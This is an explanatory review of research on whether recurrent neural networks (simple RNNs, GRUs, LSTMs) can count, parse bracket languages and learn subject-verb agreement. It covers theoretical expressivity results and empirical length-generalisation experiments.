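# Counting and verb agreement in recurrent networks: what the tests show about systematic generalisation

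## What do these tests ask of a recurrent network?

A recurrent neural network is a program that reads a sequence of symbols, such as letters, brackets or words, one at a time. After each symbol, it updates a list of numbers called its hidden state. When the network reaches the fortieth word of a sentence, the first thirty-nine can affect its output only through those numbers. Jeffrey Elman described the simplest version, called the simple recurrent network or Elman network, in 1990. Two later designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory, 1997) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit, 2014), added gates that control how much of the old state to keep.

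For about three decades, researchers have tested recurrent networks on two small problems. One is counting, such as checking whether a string has as many b's as a's or whether every opening bracket has a partner. The other is verb agreement, as in "the key to the cabinets is", where the verb has to match "key" even though "cabinets" is next to it. A person can work out the right answer to either by hand. The results bear on an older dispute about whether neural networks learn general rules or only something that resembles them within the range of their training.

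### A state that changes with every symbol

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, write a recurrent network as a single function R, which the network applies again at every step:

hₜ = R(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the current symbol, coded as a list of numbers. The network's state is hₜ₋₁ before it reads the symbol and hₜ afterwards. The starting state is usually all zeros. R is the same at every step, so the design sets no maximum input length. A second, simpler function turns the state into an output, such as "accept" or "reject", or a prediction of the next symbol. Training adjusts the numerical weights in both functions until the outputs fit the examples.

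The three designs differ in what R does. In the simple recurrent network it is

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

where W and U are tables of weights and b is a list of constants. The function tanh squashes any number into the range between −1 and 1. It turns 1 into about 0.76, 2 into 0.96 and 3 into 0.995, so large values end up crowded together near the edge. The whole state goes through this squashing at every step.

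A GRU computes a proposal pₜ in much the same way and then mixes it with the old state:

hₜ = zₜ · hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) · pₜ

The network uses the current symbol and the previous state to compute the gate zₜ, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each position in the state. That number is the weight on the old value when the network averages it with the proposal. If the old value is 0.5, the proposal is −1 and the gate is 0.75, the new value is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.125. A second gate controls how much of the old state enters the proposal. A GRU's state always stays between −1 and 1 because each new value is an average of two numbers in that range.

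The LSTM keeps a separate memory cell, cₜ, alongside the hidden state:

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · pₜ

hₜ = oₜ · g(cₜ)

The forget gate f scales the old cell value, the input gate i scales the proposal, and the output gate o controls how much of the cell the rest of the network can use. The function g is either tanh or the identity. The values of f and i need not add up to 1, unlike the two weights in the GRU's average. With both at 1, a cell that holds 2 and receives a proposal of 0.9 goes to 2.9. With f at 1 and i at 0, the cell stays the same, and with both at 0, it returns to zero. The function that computes the gates approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them, and a gate that is effectively at either limit is called saturated. A cell value can keep growing while a GRU's cannot, and this difference strongly affects which networks can count.

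### Counting with a running tally

In this literature, a "language" is a set of strings. The language a^n b^n contains every string made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. A checker can test a string by starting at zero, adding one for each a and subtracting one for each b. For aabb the count goes 1, 2, 1, 0, and the string passes because the count ends at zero. The count for abab also ends at zero, so the checker must also track whether the b's have begun, which needs only one yes-or-no memory.

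The field calls this tally a counter. Weiss and colleagues define a counter as a device that can add a fixed amount, subtract a fixed amount, and compare its value with zero. No device with a finite number of states can replace it. Suppose a machine has 100 states and reads runs of a's of every length from 1 to 101. At least two of those runs, say those of 40 and 70, must leave it in the same state. It then treats them alike, so if it accepts 40 a's followed by 40 b's, it also accepts 70 a's followed by 40 b's.

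Dyck-1, the language of correctly nested brackets of one kind, also needs a tally. An opening bracket adds one and a closing bracket subtracts one, so the string (()()) gives 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. The tally must end at zero and never fall below zero on the way. The string ())( meets the first condition but breaks the second, since its tally runs 1, 0, −1, 0. Dyck-1 is somewhat more demanding than a^n b^n, where the tally changes direction only once. In Dyck-1 it can do so any number of times, which Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) call dynamic counting in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*.

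Most experiments do not ask the network for the tally. They ask what may come next, and the right answer depends on the tally:

| Read so far | Tally | What may come next |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | a or b |
| aa | 2 | a or b |
| aab | 1 | b |
| aabb | 0 | end of string |
| ( | 1 | ( or ) |
| (( | 2 | ( or ) |
| (() | 1 | ( or ) |
| (()( | 2 | ( or ) |
| (()() | 1 | ( or ) |
| (()()) | 0 | ( or end of string |

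In a^n b^n, only one symbol is valid at each step after the first b, so Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, score only those steps. They warn that a network that always predicts b gets just one of them wrong, the end of the string, so on long strings it would pass a lenient threshold without counting anything. Dyck-1 has no such run of predictable steps, because a new bracket can always open, so they check whether the network allows the valid symbols and no others at each step.

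The form of the training matters too, since two papers may both report that an LSTM "learned" a^n b^n when the tasks were rather different. Suzgun and colleagues gave their networks the full set of permitted next symbols at each step. Weiss and colleagues used strings labelled as correct or incorrect. Lan and colleagues showed only correct strings and only the symbol that actually followed, which is harder and closer to how a language model learns.

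### Why a second kind of bracket changes the problem

Dyck-2 has round and square brackets, and a closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. So ([]) is correct and ([)] is not. Extending the method above to keep two tallies, one for each kind of bracket, does not catch this error. On ([)], the round tally runs 1, 1, 0, 0 and the square tally runs 0, 1, 1, 0. Neither goes negative and both finish at zero, so the method accepts the incorrect string.

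A stack keeps the order in which the brackets opened, which the tallies lose. It is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, like a pile of plates. On ([)], a machine with a stack stores the opening round bracket, puts the opening square one on top, and then reads a closing round bracket. The item on top is square, so the machine rejects the string at the third symbol.

With one kind of bracket, every item in a stack would be the same, so the stack would hold no information except its height, and a number can replace it. With two kinds, a run of n opening brackets can leave 2ⁿ different stacks, each of which needs a different sequence of closing brackets. Ten opening brackets can leave 1,024 different stacks, but two counters, one for each kind, can show only eleven different pairs of values after those ten brackets. Adding more counters that each change by a fixed amount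 per symbol does not solve the problem, because the number of combinations they can show grows as a power of n, which 2ⁿ eventually exceeds.

Suzgun and colleagues use this difference. They call the language that two tallies accept Shuffle-2, because each string in it consists of two Dyck-1 strings interleaved in any way. Every Dyck-2 string is also in Shuffle-2, but the correct predictions differ. After ([, a network doing Dyck-2 must allow only the square bracket to close, while one doing Shuffle-2 must allow either. A network can therefore do well on one language and badly on the other, so the comparison separates counting from nesting. Two kinds of bracket are enough to establish the principle, since with more kinds, each kind can be written as a short code of round and square brackets, although this makes the nesting deeper.

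### Which noun does the verb go with?

An advantage of bracket strings is that their rule is fully known, but *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?* (2025) cautions that such artificial languages lack many properties of natural ones. Subject–verb agreement is the usual test of structure in real sentences.

The standard example comes from psychology. In *Broken Agreement*, Bock and Miller (1991) played students openings such as "The key to the cabinets" and had them repeat each one quickly and finish the sentence. Two simple rules could supply the verb. The linear rule uses word order and makes the verb agree with the nearest noun before it, "cabinets", which gives "are". The hierarchical rule uses the structure of the sentence and makes the verb agree with the subject. The subject, [the key [to the cabinets]], refers to a key, and the inner phrase only says which one,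 so the verb is "is".

If the example is changed to "the key to the cabinet", both rules give "is", so the sentence cannot show which rule a speaker or a network follows. Most sentences are like this. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) therefore closely examine agreement attractors, which are nouns that stand between the subject and verb and differ from the subject in number. In their main task the network reads a sentence up to the verb and then predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural.

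Verb agreement requires little memory, since one singular-or-plural value is enough for a single verb. The hard part is deciding which noun should set that value and keeping later nouns from overwriting it. People also make agreement errors. In Bock and Miller's first experiment, there were 63 in 1,280 responses, and 50 of them came after a singular subject followed by a plural noun. Few people would conclude that those students did not know the English agreement rule, so an attractor error alone does not prove that a network lacks it.

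McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, use the ambiguity as a test. Their networks convert past-tense sentences to the present, and since "swam" has the same form for one animal or several, the network has to get the number from a noun. The training sentences all fit two rules, that the verb agrees with its subject and that it agrees with the nearest noun, but the rules give different answers on the test sentences. For "my zebra by the yaks swam", the subject rule gives "swims" and the nearest-noun rule gives "swim". The training data favours neither rule, so a consistent choice must come from the network's design or the way it learns.

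### Inside and outside the training range

That method works because any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. Length offers another way to exploit the same fact.

A network's training distribution is the range of examples its training data are drawn from and how often each kind occurs. Suzgun and colleagues, for instance, trained on 10,000 Dyck-1 strings of 2 to 50 symbols, then tested on 5,000 new strings in the same length range and 5,000 of 52 to 100 symbols. The first test set shows whether a network has only memorised its examples. Only the second is outside the training distribution, and processing those longer strings correctly is called length generalisation.

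Ordinary text needs a looser definition, because many next words are acceptable. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) compute perplexity, a measure of prediction error, at each position in a text and locate its lowest value within the training length. By their definition, a model generalises to a greater length if perplexity never rises above that value between that position and the greater length. They note that recurrent models can in principle read text of any length, but their performance often drops considerably past the training length.

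For a^n b^n no such adjustment is necessary, which makes it an unusually clean test. A network with a working counter and one that has merely fitted the cases up to n = 50, perhaps with a separate internal state for each, give identical answers on every string in the training range, so more tests in that range would not tell them apart. At n = 51 they can differ, and the definition of the language determines which answer is correct. Lan and colleagues start their test sets just past the longest training string. If that string has 17 a's, testing starts at 18, and a set of 2,000 strings runs to 2,017.

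When a network breaks down at counts of a few hundred, the computer's number format is not to blame, at least for counting languages where the state serves as the memory. Lan and colleagues rule it out because even 16-bit numbers hold much larger values. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because it covers only the lengths tested. To show that a network is right at every length, someone has to analyse its weights and prove it.

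Systematicity is a different property, although writers often conflate the two. It means that anyone who has one capacity also has structurally related ones. People who understand "John saw Mary" also understand "Mary saw John", and we don't meet people who understand only one. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks give no reason to expect this. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, separate the two ideas with a thought experiment about a language that has two names, a and b, one verb, R, and only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could handle all four without error using a plain list. But a list could as easily have had three entries, so it does not explain why every speaker has all four.

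Generalisation describes behaviour on new inputs, while systematicity in this sense is a dependence among capacities that needs explaining. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a behavioural test of systematicity, which checks whether a model can combine known parts that it has never been given together. The paper uses "productivity" for success on longer sequences, so in its terms a counting test measures productivity.

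The two ideas meet in the counting tests. A network that accepts 100 a's with 100 b's but rejects 300 with 300 has one capacity without a closely related one, and systematicity rules out that sort of gap. If a network accepts both, it has no such gap at those two lengths, but this may be because it has a counter or because both lengths were in its training data. To find out which, one has to examine how the network processes the strings.

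## Which recurrent networks are able to count?

A network can learn to count only if some setting of its weights allows it to. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) seems to show that such a setting exists for recurrent networks. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that these networks are Turing-complete, which means that, with suitable weights, they can carry out any computation possible on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. They estimated that a single network with 1,058 units can run any program.

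In their proof, the network stores a stack as one number between 0 and 1. Each base-4 digit after the point holds one item, with 1 standing for a stored 0 and 3 for a stored 1. To push an item, the network divides the old number by 4 and adds 1/4 for a 0 or 3/4 for a 1. An empty stack has the value 0, so pushing a 1 gives 3/4, and then pushing a 0 gives 3/16 + 1/4 = 7/16. To pop that 0, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts 1, which brings back 3/4. Because no item is stored as the digit 0 or 2, there are gaps between the possible values, and these let a single unit read the top of the stack. Two such stacks can replace a Turing machine's tape, one for everything to the left of the machine's current position and one for the rest.

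The units in this proof use a function that leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged, sets lower values to 0 and sets higher values to 1. Kilian and Siegelmann (1996), in *The Dynamic Universality of Sigmoidal Neural Networks*, extended the result to the smooth S-shaped function common in practice, provided the computation is free of noise.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes unlimited precision and unlimited time, and ordinary recurrent networks have neither. Every push moves the older items two binary places further down, and Weiss and colleagues estimate that a 32-bit number has room for roughly 15 pushes. The construction also reads its whole input before it starts to compute, then takes about four steps for each step of the Turing machine, with no limit on the total. A network in ordinary use takes one step per symbol and must give its answer when the string ends.

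According to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), recurrent networks with on-off units, fixed precision and a constant amount of work per symbol can recognise only the languages that a finite-state machine can. Without the limits on precision and work per symbol, recurrent networks are Turing-complete. Counting takes more than a finite-state machine but less than a Turing machine, so neither result shows which practical designs can count. Weiss and colleagues kept both limits and compared the designs with a machine that has little besides counters.

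### The real-time counter machine

A k-counter machine is a finite-state machine with k counters attached. In the version Weiss and colleagues use, each symbol makes the machine add one to a counter, subtract one, reset it to zero or leave it alone. The machine can check whether a counter is zero but cannot otherwise read its value. A "real-time" machine takes exactly one step per symbol. This restriction is severe, because a machine with two counters and unlimited time is already Turing-complete, as William Merrill notes in *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020).

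For a^n b^n, the machine's only counter is the tally described earlier. The machine also has three states, one for the a's, one for the b's, and one that permanently rejects the string if an a follows a b.

A second counter extends the method to a^n b^n c^n, the language of strings with a run of a's, then equally long runs of b's and c's. Each a adds one to the first counter. Each b subtracts one from the first and adds one to the second, and each c subtracts one from the second. On aabbcc the counters go through (1,0), (2,0), (1,1), (0,2), (0,1), (0,0). On aabbbc they end at (−1,2), so the machine rejects the string.

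The ability to count does not fit the Chomsky hierarchy, the usual ranking of languages. The hierarchy starts with regular languages, which finite-state machines recognise. Context-free languages come next and need a stack, followed by context-sensitive languages, which need memory that grows in proportion to the string's length. The language a^n b^n is context-free, while a^n b^n c^n is context-sensitive and too hard for a single stack. A counter machine accepts both, but it fails on palindromes with a marker in the middle, such as abbxbba, which form a context-free language that a stack handles easily.

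The proof works by counting configurations, like the argument about two kinds of bracket. After n symbols, each counter holds a whole number between −n and n, so a machine with |Q| states and k counters can be in at most |Q| · (2n + 1)^k configurations. With ten states and two counters, that is 7,290 configurations after 13 symbols. But there are 8,192 strings of 13 a's and b's, so two different strings must leave the machine in the same configuration. Adding the marker and the reverse of the first string to both makes only the first a palindrome, but the machine must give the same answer for each. A machine with more states or counters fails in the same way on longer strings.

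### How an LSTM cell becomes a counter

Weiss and colleagues point out that the LSTM's update rule, cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · pₜ, contains every operation a counter needs. When the gates f and i are 0 or 1, the cell can add the proposal p, keep its value or reset to zero. If p is 1 or −1, each addition raises or lowers the cell's value by one.

These settings need saturated gates, and even a small shortfall matters. If the forget gate is 0.99 instead of 1, and each a in the input adds 1, the cell can never pass 100, because at 100 it loses as much per step as it gains. But saturating a gate doesn't require finely adjusted weights, because the gate's input only has to be large, and making it larger still changes almost nothing.

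The rest of the network receives the cell state through hₜ = oₜ · g(cₜ). If g is tanh, the network can still distinguish zero from any other count, but it cannot reliably compare two large counts, since tanh(10) and tanh(11) both round to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. Using the identity for g avoids this. Some LSTM variants tie the gates together so that i is always 1 − f. This removes the counter, because the update becomes an average like the GRU's.

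In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) used the recipe to build a complete network for a^n b^n. They set every weight by hand so that they could compare the network's training loss with that of trained networks. The network's cell has three positions. The third holds the count, and the other two hold a constant 1 that the network stores when it reads the start marker.

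The input and forget gates have a constant input of 127, which puts them so close to 1 that a computer stores them as exactly 1. For the third position, the input to the proposal's tanh is 127 for an a and −127 for a b, so the proposal is 1 or −1. The cell therefore holds the number of a's minus the number of b's. All the weights from the previous hidden state are zero, so only the cell carries information from one step to the next.

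The output gate then works as a mask. It opens the first position when the network reads the start marker, the second for an a and the third for a b, and keeps the others shut. This is what happens on aabb:

| Symbol read | Proposal for the count | Count in the cell | Hidden state | Predicted next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | (0.76, 0, 0) | a (70%) or end (30%) |
| a | 1 | 1 | (0, 0.76, 0) | a (70%) or b (30%) |
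| a | 1 | 2 | (0, 0.76, 0) | a (70%) or b (30%) |
| b | −1 | 1 | (0, 0, 0.76) | b |
| b | −1 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | end |

The 0.76 is tanh(1). The percentages match the process that generates the strings, which adds another pair of letters with probability 0.7 and otherwise stops. While the network is reading a's, the mask hides the count, because either an a or a b may come next, whatever the count is. After a b, the third position is active as long as the count is above zero, and the output layer predicts another b. When the count reaches zero, the whole hidden state is zero, so the prediction depends only on the output layer's constant terms, which Lan and colleagues set to predict the end of the string.

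Unlike the counter machine, this network needs no rejecting state for strings such as aaba. After aab, it gives almost all the probability to b, which makes the a that follows nearly impossible under its predictions. The network was right on every string with n from 1 to 1,500, and because its gates are exact, the same reasoning applies to any n for which the computer can store the count exactly.

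### Squashing, averaging and ReLU

In a simple recurrent network, any count kept in the state passes through tanh at every step. If each a adds 0.1 to the state before tanh is applied, the state runs 0.100, 0.197, 0.289 and so on, rising by less each time, and levels off at about 0.61. After thirty a's, one more changes it by less than a millionth. A smaller increment lets the network count further, but even with an increment of 0.001 the state levels off near 0.14. Weiss and colleagues accept that such a network could make its increment small enough for the counts it meets in training, but the count breaks down beyond that range.

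A network might instead store the count as binary digits in several positions, with a positive value for 1 and a negative value for 0. In an appendix, Weiss and colleagues prove that a single-layer simple recurrent network cannot do this for a counter of three or more digits that goes up on one symbol and down on another. The symbol's contribution is added to that of the old state, so the values that enter tanh after the "up" symbol differ from those after the "down" symbol by a constant, whatever the old state. Consider the middle digit of a three-digit counter. From 001, going up gives 010 and going down gives 000, so "up" must push the middle digit higher than "down" does. From 011, going up gives 100 and going down gives 010, so "up" must push the middle digit lower than "down" does. The same constant would have to be both positive and negative. The proof rules out only this coding, though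 they think it unlikely that training on short strings would produce any scheme that carries over to digits the network has never used.

GRUs have trouble counting because they average the old state with a proposed new one, which keeps the state between −1 and 1. Weiss and colleagues mention one way to count within that range, by shrinking the state by a fixed factor at each symbol. With the gate at 0.5 and the proposal at 0, a state that starts at 1 becomes 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The GRU cannot undo the halving, so to count down it needs a second position that shrinks on each b, and it must then compare the two. The gate must also hold an exact value in the middle of its range. If it is at 0.51 instead of 0.5, the state after 100 symbols is about seven times too large, and the count is off by nearly three. An LSTM's counting gates avoid this sensitivity because they stay at the limits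 of their range.

A simple recurrent network can count if it uses ReLU in place of tanh. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the state can keep growing. The network needs two positions in its state, one to count the a's and another to count the b's, and its output layers check whether the counts are equal. On aabb the pair runs (1,0), (2,0), (2,1), (2,2). A single position that went up for each a and down for each b could not fall below zero, so on aabbb it would run 1, 2, 1, 0, 0 and the string would seem balanced. Networks can therefore count without the LSTM's gates, although Weiss and colleagues note that ReLU networks are notoriously hard to train.

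### How precise does a counter have to be?

The claim that an LSTM of finite precision can count without bound conflicts with the fact that a fixed number of bits can hold only a fixed number of values. Any network that uses such numbers is therefore, strictly speaking, a finite-state machine. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks with finite precision, including those with ReLU, recognise exactly the regular languages. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, trace such contradictions to different assumptions about arithmetic and list Weiss and colleagues' paper among those that do not fully specify the details of finite precision.

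In one of their examples, 2²⁴ + 1 equals 2²⁴ in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, because the format can't store the last binary digit. The hand-built LSTM would therefore stop counting at 16,777,216. Given 16,777,217 a's followed by the same number of b's, it would predict the end of the string one b too early. In the standard 16-bit format, it would stop counting at 2,048.

In practice, the LSTM has a dependable way to move a value up and down in equal steps, and the GRU does not. The LSTM does this by ordinary addition, which works over a range much longer than any test string in this literature. The GRU's limitation is not a shortage of available values, since the range from −1 to 1 contains about two billion different 32-bit numbers, far more than the LSTM's counter ever uses. It is fair to call the LSTM's counting method "unbounded", although the term is only approximate for the machine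 that runs it.

If a count has a fixed limit, the GRU's handicap largely disappears, because a finite-state machine can keep the count and a GRU can imitate any finite-state machine. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) includes a demanding example, in which the task is to rewrite a ReLU network as a GRU that matches its outputs for up to 1,048,576 steps. The ReLU network contains two linked counters that reset to zero after at most a few hundred steps. A count stored directly in the GRU would drift because tanh distorts it at every step, so the paper's solution builds its logic from gates saturated so strongly that they are exactly 0 or 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

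### A hierarchy of architectures

Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020) formalised the role of saturation in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*. They multiply all the weights in a network by the same factor and let that factor grow without limit, which drives every gate to 0 or 1 and every tanh to -1 or 1. They rank the resulting "saturated" networks by how much memory they have and by whether they are rationally recurrent, a property explained below.

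Memory here means the number of bits needed to tell apart the states that a network can reach on strings of up to n symbols. A finite-state machine needs the same number of bits however long the strings are. A counter needs about log n bits. After 1,000 symbols, for example, it can hold any of 2,001 values, from −1,000 to 1,000, which take 11 bits to represent. A network that stored every string exactly would need about n bits.

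| Saturated network | Memory | Rationally recurrent? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | constant | yes |
| GRU | constant | yes |
| QRNN | log n | yes |
| LSTM | log n | no |
| Network with an added stack | n | no |

The QRNN, or quasi-recurrent network, resembles an LSTM, except that its gates depend on the last few symbols instead of the hidden state. It can count, but its count cannot affect what it does next. Rational recurrence roughly captures this limitation. Formally, a network is rationally recurrent if weighted finite automata can compute its state. Such an automaton has a number on each transition, multiplies the numbers along every path that fits the string, and adds the products.

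Merrill and colleagues show that an LSTM can compute a function that no weighted finite automaton can. The function is a count of a's minus b's that stops at zero, so on abbb it runs 1, 0, 0, 0. An LSTM can compute it because the hidden state indicates when the cell is at zero, and the network can use this to close the input gate before the next b takes effect.

This difference and the decoder (the layers that read the final state) both affect which languages the networks can recognise. The simplest decoder takes a weighted sum of the state and accepts the string if the sum is above a threshold. For a^n b^n, it would have to accept when the number of a's minus the number of b's is 0 and reject when it is −1 or 1, which is impossible with a weighted sum of a plain tally. An LSTM avoids this problem by keeping two counts that stop at zero, one for surplus a's and one for surplus b's. Both are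 zero only when the string has equal numbers of a's and b's. The QRNN needs a second decoder layer or a second recurrent layer.

A one-layer QRNN cannot recognise the language a^n b^n followed by any string, whatever decoder it is given. It would have to detect when the number of b's equals the number of a's and retain that information as later symbols arrive. Merrill and colleagues prove this with two strings made of long alternating runs of a's and b's. In the first string, the first run of b's is as long as the run of a's before it. The second string is the same except that one b is moved from that run to the next run of b's, so the first two runs no longer match in length. The QRNN performs the same counter updates on both strings in a different order and ends in the same state.

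The theorems concern saturated networks, and the authors only conjecture that the ranking carries over to ordinary trained ones. Their supporting experiments had to be corrected because the QRNN they had trained ties its input and forget gates as i = 1 − f, the arrangement that stops an LSTM from counting, while the QRNN in the theory has separate gates. When they repeated the experiments with the right version, the broad pattern held, but one result changed. On strings of 64 symbols, the length used in training, the one-layer QRNN with the simple decoder scored 100% on a language that it cannot recognise according to the theory, the strings in which the numbers of a's and b's differ by less than five. Its accuracy dropped earlier than the other networks' as the strings grew longer. The authors' explanation is that random strings of 64 symbols are unlikely to contain a difference that did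 not occur in training, so a network with no real counter can still do well.

Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extend these results in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* by dropping the idealised gates and letting precision grow with the length of the input. They study nonlinear networks whose update is a small multi-layer ReLU network. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length, as storing a count requires, these networks can simulate any real-time counter machine. They can also solve a version of the problem of deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph, which is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with logarithmic memory. If the number of bits may grow as a power of the length, the networks can again store a stack in a fraction, and they can solve problems as hard as any that a computer can solve in polynomial time. On this scale of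 precision, the counter machine lies between the finite-state machine of fixed precision and the Turing machine of 1992.

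## How far beyond their training lengths do trained networks count?

The hand-built LSTM of the previous section was right on every string up to n = 1,500 because its designers set its weights exactly. Networks that learn their weights from examples usually handle strings longer than any in their training data, sometimes ten or more times longer, before they begin to make mistakes. The length at which mistakes begin depends on the network, its training data and, to a surprising extent, how the researchers score the results.

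### Simple recurrent networks in the 1990s

Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained 20 simple recurrent networks, each with two hidden units, on a^n b^n. The 356 training strings had n from 1 to 11. Shorter strings were more common; 129 were ab, and seven had n = 11. The strings followed one another without a break, so after the last b the network had to predict the a that began the next string.

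The test covered every n from 1 to 30. After two million training symbols, four networks were right up to n = 12 and one reached n = 18. The rest had learned only to predict the symbol they had just read. After another million symbols, no network was right beyond n = 11, and many of those that had generalised went back to repeating their input. Yet when Wiles and Elman slightly adjusted the recurrent weights of their best network by hand, its range grew to n = 85, which shows that the design allowed a much better solution than training found.

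Wiles and Elman found a hidden unit that oscillated, where they had expected one whose value rose with each a. With each a, the unit jumped from one side of a fixed value to the other and landed a little closer to it. The first b switched that unit off and a second unit on, and the second unit then swung outwards until it crossed the threshold for predicting a new string. Wiles and Elman compare this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

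In a simplified version, each a halves the distance from the fixed value and each b doubles it. Starting from a distance of 1, three a's reduce it to 1/8 and three b's bring it back to 1. The two factors have to cancel exactly. If each b multiplies the distance by 1.9 instead of 2, returning to 1 takes about 8% more b's than there were a's, and by n = 13 the network predicts the start of the next string a whole symbol late.

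Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, contrast counting with the way a recurrent network imitates a finite-state machine. In the imitation, each state of the machine corresponds to a region of the network's state space, whereas a counting network relies on the movement of its activations. Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, showed that a simple recurrent network can learn a language by counting up and down. Rodriguez (2001), in *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting*, added tasks in which the network also copies and stores a count.

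### LSTMs from 2001 to 2019

LSTMs counted much further beyond their training lengths than earlier recurrent networks. In *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, Gers and Schmidhuber say LSTM variants were, to their knowledge, the first recurrent networks to learn a^n b^n c^n. Lan and colleagues report that in the 2001 experiments, an LSTM trained on 16,000 strings of a^n b^n with n up to 30 was correct up to n = 1,000. Another, trained on 51,000 strings of a^n b^n c^n with n up to 40, was correct up to n = 500.

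These LSTMs had peephole connections, which let the gates use the memory cell's value directly. cybertronai's *anbn anbncn*, a public reimplementation, also generalises to much larger n after training on n from 1 to 10. According to its documentation, this works because the peepholes make the gates sensitive to the exact count.

Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, in *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, returned to a^n b^n c^n with shorter training strings. When they trained ten LSTMs by ordinary gradient descent on n from 1 to 10, the networks reached n = 28 on average and n = 52 at best. They then trained on the same strings with a Kalman filter, which uses all the data so far to adjust the weights. The average rose to n = 434, and the best network reached n = 2,743. With a different initial setting of the filter, one run reached n = 10,000, the longest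 length tested. The architecture was the same throughout, so the limit of 52 came from the weights gradient descent found.

Weiss and colleagues examined how errors begin in an LSTM and a GRU, each with a ten-number state, trained to label strings as correct or incorrect. On a^n b^n, with n up to 100 in training, the LSTM labelled strings correctly up to n = 256. Beyond that, it rejected strings with equal numbers of a's and b's and for a while accepted those with one extra b. The GRU made errors even within the training range. It accepted strings with one extra b from n = 39, and also those with two extra from n = 98.

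The LSTM trained on a^n b^n c^n with n up to 50 classified strings correctly up to n = 100. Beyond that it also accepted strings with an extra b, and after n = 120 it rejected the correct strings. Plots of its cell state showed two dimensions acting as counters, whereas the GRU's state had no such clear pattern.

Suzgun and colleagues trained ten networks of each kind, each with only three hidden units, on the more demanding Dyck-1, using strings of up to 50 symbols. On strings of 52 to 100 symbols, nine of the ten LSTMs got all 5,000 right and the tenth made one error. The median GRU got 84% right and the median simple recurrent network 7%. The simple networks had hardly learned the task even at the training lengths, where their median on new strings was 42%.

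The LSTMs were slightly less reliable when they had to keep more counts. On strings that freely interleaved six kinds of bracket, which require six separate counts, their median score on the long strings was 98%, but the worst network scored 83%. Suzgun and colleagues concluded from the Dyck-1 scores that LSTMs can perform unbounded dynamic counting, although their longest test strings were only twice as long as those in training.

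### A thousand brackets

In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) kept the same training set-up and added a test of 100 strings, each 1,000 symbols long. They reported results for ten networks of each type, all with a single recurrent cell. They trained 30 ReLU networks and kept the best ten because many did not learn Dyck-1 at all.

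| Network | Correct strings, 52–100 symbols | Average position of first error, 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 917 |
| ReLU | 74% | 872 |
| GRU | 92.5% | 473 |

No LSTM or GRU got any of the 1,000-symbol strings right. One of the ten ReLU networks got four right, and the others got none.

The LSTM may have miscounted before its first output error at position 917. The output depends only on whether the tally is zero, so a counter can be wrong by a large amount while the tally is high, and the mistake appears only when the tally comes back down.

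### How small errors add up

Lan and colleagues observe that papers on this subject often don't explain why a network stops generalising at some arbitrary length. Weiss and colleagues attribute their LSTM's limit to gates that are not fully saturated. They illustrate this with a counter that goes up by 0.99 for each a and down by 0.98 for each b. After 98 a's the counter is at 97.02. The next 98 b's subtract 96.04 and leave 0.98, the size of one more downward step, so the network predicts a 99th b. Weiss and colleagues saw the same kind of error after n = 256.

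Some networks use unequal steps to count. Gers and colleagues found that their LSTMs tended to count up in slightly smaller steps than they counted down, which carries the counter past zero on the last b. But once the differences add up to a whole step, the counter crosses zero one b too soon. To be right up to n = 500, such a counter needs steps that differ by less than about one part in 500, and to be right up to n = 10,000, less than about one part in 10,000.

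A forget gate slightly below 1 causes a different kind of drift. Suppose the gate is at 0.999 and every bracket moves the counter by exactly 1. The cell loses a thousandth of its value at each step, so 500 opening brackets bring the counter to about 394 instead of 500. The leak continues to shrink the count during the closing brackets, so the counter reaches zero after about 332 of them. The network then predicts that the string is complete at position 832, with 168 brackets still open.

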